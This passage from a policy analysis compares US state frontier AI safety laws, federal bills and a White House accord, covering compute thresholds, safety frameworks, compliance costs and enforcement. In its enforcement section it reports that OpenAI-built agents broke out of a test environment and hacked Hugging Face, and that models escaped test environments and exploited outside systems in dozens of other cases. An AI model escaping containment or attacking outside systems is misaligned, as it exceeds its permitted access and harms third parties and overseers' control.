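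Party politics can't fully explain the differences among the bills, because the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, alongside the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer. The three had already published an outline in November, announced in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would need much more Republican support to pass both chambers, and Trump, who wants a single federal standard, could veto a bill that left state laws in place.

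A floor would also avoid a gap in regulation before the federal rules take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If Congress passed it on February 1, 2027, the main duties would begin around August 1, 2028. A ceiling that took effect on the first day would leave few rules of any kind during those 18 months. With a floor, SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 would continue to apply, and Illinois's first audits would begin before most of the federal system did.

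A floor might cost developers less than the patchwork argument suggests. Suppose the revised FRONTIER Act kept the July bill's reporting deadline and audits while leaving stronger state rules alone. The three state laws would then fare as follows:

- **SB 53** would remain in force, but its 15-day deadline would rarely matter, because companies would already have to report within 72 hours. California could accept the federal report in place of its own.
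- **The RAISE Act** would have the same deadline as the federal law. New York could also accept the federal report, provided the company sent the state a copy.
- **SB 315** would require an audit much like the federal one. Illinois would have to accept federal compliance for the whole Act if the federal standard met its conditions, which the July bill's audit and reporting rules appear close to doing.

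Companies would still owe California and New York their other filings, but one framework, one audit and one incident report could meet most of the requirements in all three states. That would remove much of the cost of the patchwork without preemption. If the federal rule were stricter than every state's on every point, a federal floor would burden companies little more than a ceiling with the same rules.

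Developers would still not know what states might add later. A federal floor would not protect them if California widened its reporting duty or gave itself a shutdown power, as Newsom recommended in November. People who oppose any state control over frontier models will reasonably find the December bills no better on that point than no federal law. But the bills could be a considerable improvement for people who object to duplicate paperwork, if state agencies used their powers to accept federal reports.

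### The White House accord

While Congress debated, the White House negotiated directly with the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with four safety commitments but no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration published agreed deadlines on December 3. The companies had negotiated them with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

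By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

One clear advantage of the accord over the bills is speed. If the companies keep to the dates, they will have hired auditors a full year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. The same auditors could perhaps do the Illinois audits too, if they met the state's rules on competence and independence. The accord also applies nationwide, and it involves federal officials with access to intelligence, as OpenAI wanted in 2024.

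The pledges are still not the national standard that the patchwork argument calls for, because they are voluntary, bind only the companies that signed, and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company is to adopt its own internal standards, so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different sets of rules, which would be another kind of patchwork.

The accord doesn't relieve anyone of state duties either. A voluntary agreement can't preempt SB 53, and none of the published commitments sets an incident-reporting standard that California could designate in place of its own. Starting January 1, 2027, the signatories that are large frontier developers will have to comply with New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's, whether or not they have hired their auditors.

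## What the state laws have required of the few developers they cover

No official list of large frontier developers exists yet. California doesn't make companies register, and a company can cross the 10^26 threshold months before it releases anything. New York's new office will publish the names of developers that file with it after the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Until then, any count depends on outside estimates of computing power and on what companies disclose.

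### How many companies the laws reach

Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* has the shortest published list. As of January 26, 2026, it named OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI as the only large one, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million. The claim that only OpenAI is large is doubtful, because a company must count its affiliates' revenue, as JD Supra's compliance guide *California SB 53* explains. xAI had merged with the social network X in March 2025, and X's revenue alone was probably well above $500 million.

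Anthropic was missing from the list, although it had published a framework to comply with SB 53 a month earlier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. This helps explain Anthropic's absence. Outside estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

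*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic later clarified that these figures include reinforcement learning, the stage of training that follows a model's initial training on text. SB 53 counts that stage too. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) explains that a developer must add up the original training run, any fine-tuning, any reinforcement learning and any other material modification.

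"Most" allows for exceptions, and a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or even starts to train, a single model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations and that several of its smaller Opus models used less. Kaplan's statement is a reason not to put much weight on outside guesses like this one. But Anthropic's own conduct also suggests that it is a frontier developer, since it endorsed SB 53 as a law for "frontier AI developers like ourselves."

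Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test, so their status depends only on whether they have trained a model above the compute threshold. The laws probably cover about five large frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The number could be slightly higher if a company such as Microsoft or Amazon has also crossed the compute threshold.

The threshold is high, but a well-funded startup could reach it. Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 116 days. At $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $140 million. Because the threshold is fixed, reaching it will cost less as chips improve.

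That is why forecasts of covered models rise so steeply. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and that between 103 and 306 would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. An analysis cited on JD Supra projected about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

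These forecasts count models rather than companies. Five companies with thirty models between them would need only five safety frameworks, but up to thirty release reports. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that forecasters may have overestimated how much computing power leading models would use. The forecasts could also be too low, because Epoch AI, a research group, warns that its projections probably miss some models as a threshold falls behind the frontier and developers document the models above it less fully.

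### Duties on the company and duties on the model

SB 53 has no rule for when a company stops being a frontier developer. A company that trained one sufficiently large model in 2025 apparently remains a frontier developer even if all its later models are smaller. But most of the paperwork the law requires is for frontier models. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a developer must publish a report before it makes a new frontier model available to others. It doesn't have to do this for a smaller model.

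Suppose a company with $3 billion in revenue trained model A with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and trains model B with 6 × 10^25 in 2026.

| Duty under SB 53 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the model in the safety framework | Yes | No |
| Publish a report at release | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of assessed risks from internal use | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | No |

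The company must also protect whistleblowers and run an anonymous reporting channel. Those duties apply because it is a large frontier developer, so they continue whichever models it releases.

If the company then spends another 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning for model B, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26. Model B is now a frontier model, and every duty in the table applies to it.

Incident reporting is limited in the same way, because the enacted definitions refer to frontier models. The Institute for Law & AI seems to have quoted an earlier draft. Its version uses the broader term "foundation model," which would cover model B, and requires developers to report a weight theft that results in property loss. The enacted text requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury.

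Developers now often use one model to write training data for another, or train a small model to imitate a large one. The rule for counting operations leaves open whether this work counts. It can use a lot of computing power, and Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* finds that regulations often leave it out. If the company used 5 × 10^25 operations to generate training data for model B, it could argue that they were not part of model B's training, and a regulator could argue that they were.

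Some of the most capable models may therefore need no state paperwork, which makes the laws cheaper to obey than their critics might expect but is a serious weakness in laws meant to cover the most dangerous models. Epoch AI notes that when Europe drafted its AI Act, initial training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's computing power, and more computing power in initial training usually meant a more capable model. That relationship has since weakened.

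### What the companies had already published

All five companies had published a safety framework before Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, lists the versions then in use.

| Company | Framework | Date of version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 15, 2025 |
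| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | May 14, 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 | July 14, 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 20, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | September 22, 2025 |

The companies already had frameworks, but they had been free to abandon them. The main change was that the laws now required each company to publish a framework and follow it. John Bailey, in a report for AEI, considers this the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

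Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, becoming the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It sets out capability tiers for these risks and describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents.

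Anthropic said in its announcement that the framework would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements." This is good evidence, at least for one company, against the fear that every government will require its own framework. Anthropic didn't name the other requirements, but New York's are an obvious candidate because they cover the same ten topics as California's.

Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. This makes legal sense, because an ambitious promise in the compliance framework could lead to a fine. Anthropic can revise a promise in the voluntary policy more freely, though it still can't make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The drawback for the public is that the state may be unable to enforce the company's most ambitious commitments.

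To meet SB 53, OpenAI and Anthropic needed to extend their voluntary policies in different areas. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy set formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, but treated cyberattacks as a subject for further investigation. Anthropic's compliance framework brought cyberattacks into the main system. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already tracked cyberattacks, along with biological and chemical threats and AI self-improvement. It put nuclear and radiological threats, and models that undermine safeguards, on a secondary list of research areas with weaker commitments. OpenAI most needed to develop these secondary areas, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear and radiological weapons and models that evade control.

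The additions look modest compared with what both companies already had. Anthropic described much of its framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. It had also long published system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities and safety tests, so the release reports required by SB 53 added little.

The less visible duties probably required more new work. Besides sending the state quarterly risk summaries, a company must give monthly updates to any employee who reports a concern through the anonymous channel and tell its board about disclosures every quarter, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. These tasks aren't technically difficult, but they recur, and a company can't meet them with documents it already has.

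Covering Europe with a single framework is harder. The law firm Steptoe, in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, calls the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models the closest existing legislation to SB 53 and advises companies to consider the two together. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, match companies' existing practices to the European code's safety measures, which is roughly what a compliance team would need to do.

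SB 53 only requires a company to explain its approach and then follow it. Signatories to the European code also commit to deciding whether to develop or release a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, and to assigning responsibility for those risks at every level of the company.

A company could write one framework to the European standard and publish it everywhere, but California could then enforce every commitment in it that went beyond SB 53. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer two documents, even if the technical work behind them were identical.

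### What compliance costs

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics think the law could be unduly burdensome, while the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "very light-touch." Figures for the hours, staff or money that compliance takes would help settle the disagreement, but the debate has mostly gone on without them. OpenAI's 2024 letter and Weinberg's article gave none, and Anthropic's account of its framework doesn't mention what the work cost or how many people did it.

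The committee's analysis marked SB 53 as having a fiscal effect, meaning an effect on the state's budget, which includes what agencies spend to administer a bill. Even a precise estimate of that effect would be little help in working out what OpenAI or Google pays to comply.

A rough calculation, using assumed numbers rather than any company's estimates, at least shows how large the costs would have to be to matter. If a large frontier developer employed 20 people full-time on the three state laws, at $400,000 each per year, it would spend $8 million a year. That is 1.6 percent of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million and 0.08 percent for one with $10 billion. Only part of that spending would be a patchwork cost, because the company would need most of the same people to comply with Illinois's law alone.

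The best-known dollar figure in debates over state patchworks comes from privacy law. In *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, estimated that if all fifty states passed their own privacy laws, those laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over a decade.

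That figure is so large mainly because privacy laws cover so many businesses. ITIF estimated that small businesses would bear more than $20 billion of the yearly cost, and none of them is a large frontier developer. Five AI companies would each have to spend almost $20 billion a year on frameworks, reports and audits to reach $98 billion, whereas in the example above all five together would spend $40 million.

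Complying with a privacy law also takes a different kind of work from complying with a frontier AI law. A privacy law can change how a company handles every customer's data, so the company may have to rebuild databases and answer thousands of requests to see or delete personal information. A safety framework costs about the same to write whether a model has a million users or a billion. ITIF's total also includes spending that a single national privacy law would require, so even for privacy it doesn't measure the cost of differences between state laws.

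In one respect, though, covering only a few companies makes compliance more expensive for each of them. Thousands of businesses need help with privacy law, so vendors can sell them all the same software and spread its cost. Five frontier developers are a tiny market, so each will have to do much of the work itself. They will also compete for the few auditors who understand frontier models. The cost per company could therefore be higher than for a privacy law, even though the national total is far smaller.

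### Enforcement so far

Of the three state frontier laws, only California's has taken effect, so only California could have enforced one so far. Little information is public yet. OES, the state agency that receives incident reports, doesn't have to publish its first yearly summary until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how many reports companies have filed.

In the best-known incident of 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California concluded the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Pho also reports that Senator Wiener thought Newsom should have chosen Wiener's original bill, SB 1047.

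The state's conclusion fits the statute, which counts most incidents only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition, so the hack probably wouldn't have required a report there either.

This considerably weakens the complaint about three different reporting systems. In November, the Governor of California referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. If most of them were like the Hugging Face hack, a year with an alarming number of incidents would have produced very few state filings. This also suggests that the reporting threshold is too high. Lowering it would make more incidents reportable, so the differences between states would matter more.

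In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability "High," and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against misaligned behavior. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model with High cyber capability could also act autonomously over long periods, and it did not think this model could.

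OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. SB 53 makes such ambiguity a legal risk, because companies wrote much of their frameworks as internal policy and the state can now enforce them as binding commitments. From 2028, when all three framework requirements apply, three attorneys general could each interpret the same sentence, and one might accept OpenAI's reading while another sued.

California is still building the capacity to judge such questions. The Institute for Law & AI argues that OES and the attorney general need access to specialized expertise, and points out that OES lacks clear power to make a company change its behavior. The state has begun hiring. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, has since joined OES. One hire does not amount to the competition for scarce experts that OpenAI predicted in 2024, but that competition would become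 more likely if ten states each tried to build a similar team.

### How the burden could grow

People who worry about a patchwork can fairly reply that it is too early to judge. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the companies have not yet had to comply with three laws at once. The compliance costs so far come from one modest law, and California is already considering much more regulation.

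The November recommendations are the best evidence for this view. Besides the shutdown power and wider incident reporting, the Governor of California proposed independent testing and verification at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. He also proposed letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. If the Legislature required the independent testing, a developer could need continuous technical evaluation for California in addition to the yearly compliance audit for Illinois.

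The recommendations' baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies." If the Legislature took that literally, the argument that these laws burden only a handful of very rich firms would no longer hold, and the comparison with privacy law would fit much better.

California's September laws on verification organizations and auditors could complicate audits further. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, writes that the state must publish its criteria for independent verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and that AI auditors must register starting in 2029. An auditor hired to satisfy Illinois might then also need to register in California.

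The threshold may also change. California must review its definitions by January 2027, and Kaplan's disclosure gives it a good reason to lower the 10^26 figure or replace it with a test of what models can do. But Epoch AI argues that a fixed threshold will capture more and more models unless regulators raise it. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 and New York kept its own, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would need a release report in California but not in New York, and the states would disagree for the first time about which models count. Ziosi and colleagues still treat which companies California should cover, and how detailed their frameworks should be, as open questions.

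More companies will probably grow large enough to be covered, even if no state changes its law. The law firm Orrick expects cheaper computing and continued investment to bring more developers under California's act (*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The change could be abrupt. A startup that has trained one model using more than 10^26 operations and earns $480 million in 2026 would have only the lighter duties during 2027 and would need no safety framework.

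If the startup earns $520 million in 2027, California will treat it as a large frontier developer from January 1, 2028. It will then need a safety framework, quarterly risk summaries and an anonymous reporting channel. It will also have to register and pay fees in New York and Illinois, and Illinois will require an audit after a 90-day grace period. The startup has far fewer lawyers than Google, and an extra $40 million in revenue will have brought it all of these duties at once.

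The startup could learn from the five larger companies' frameworks, and it would know a year or more ahead that it was approaching the threshold. But differences between state laws would matter more to it than to the larger companies. Registering twice, following three sets of guidance and finding an acceptable auditor would cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so these tasks would take a much larger share of the startup's budget than of OpenAI's.
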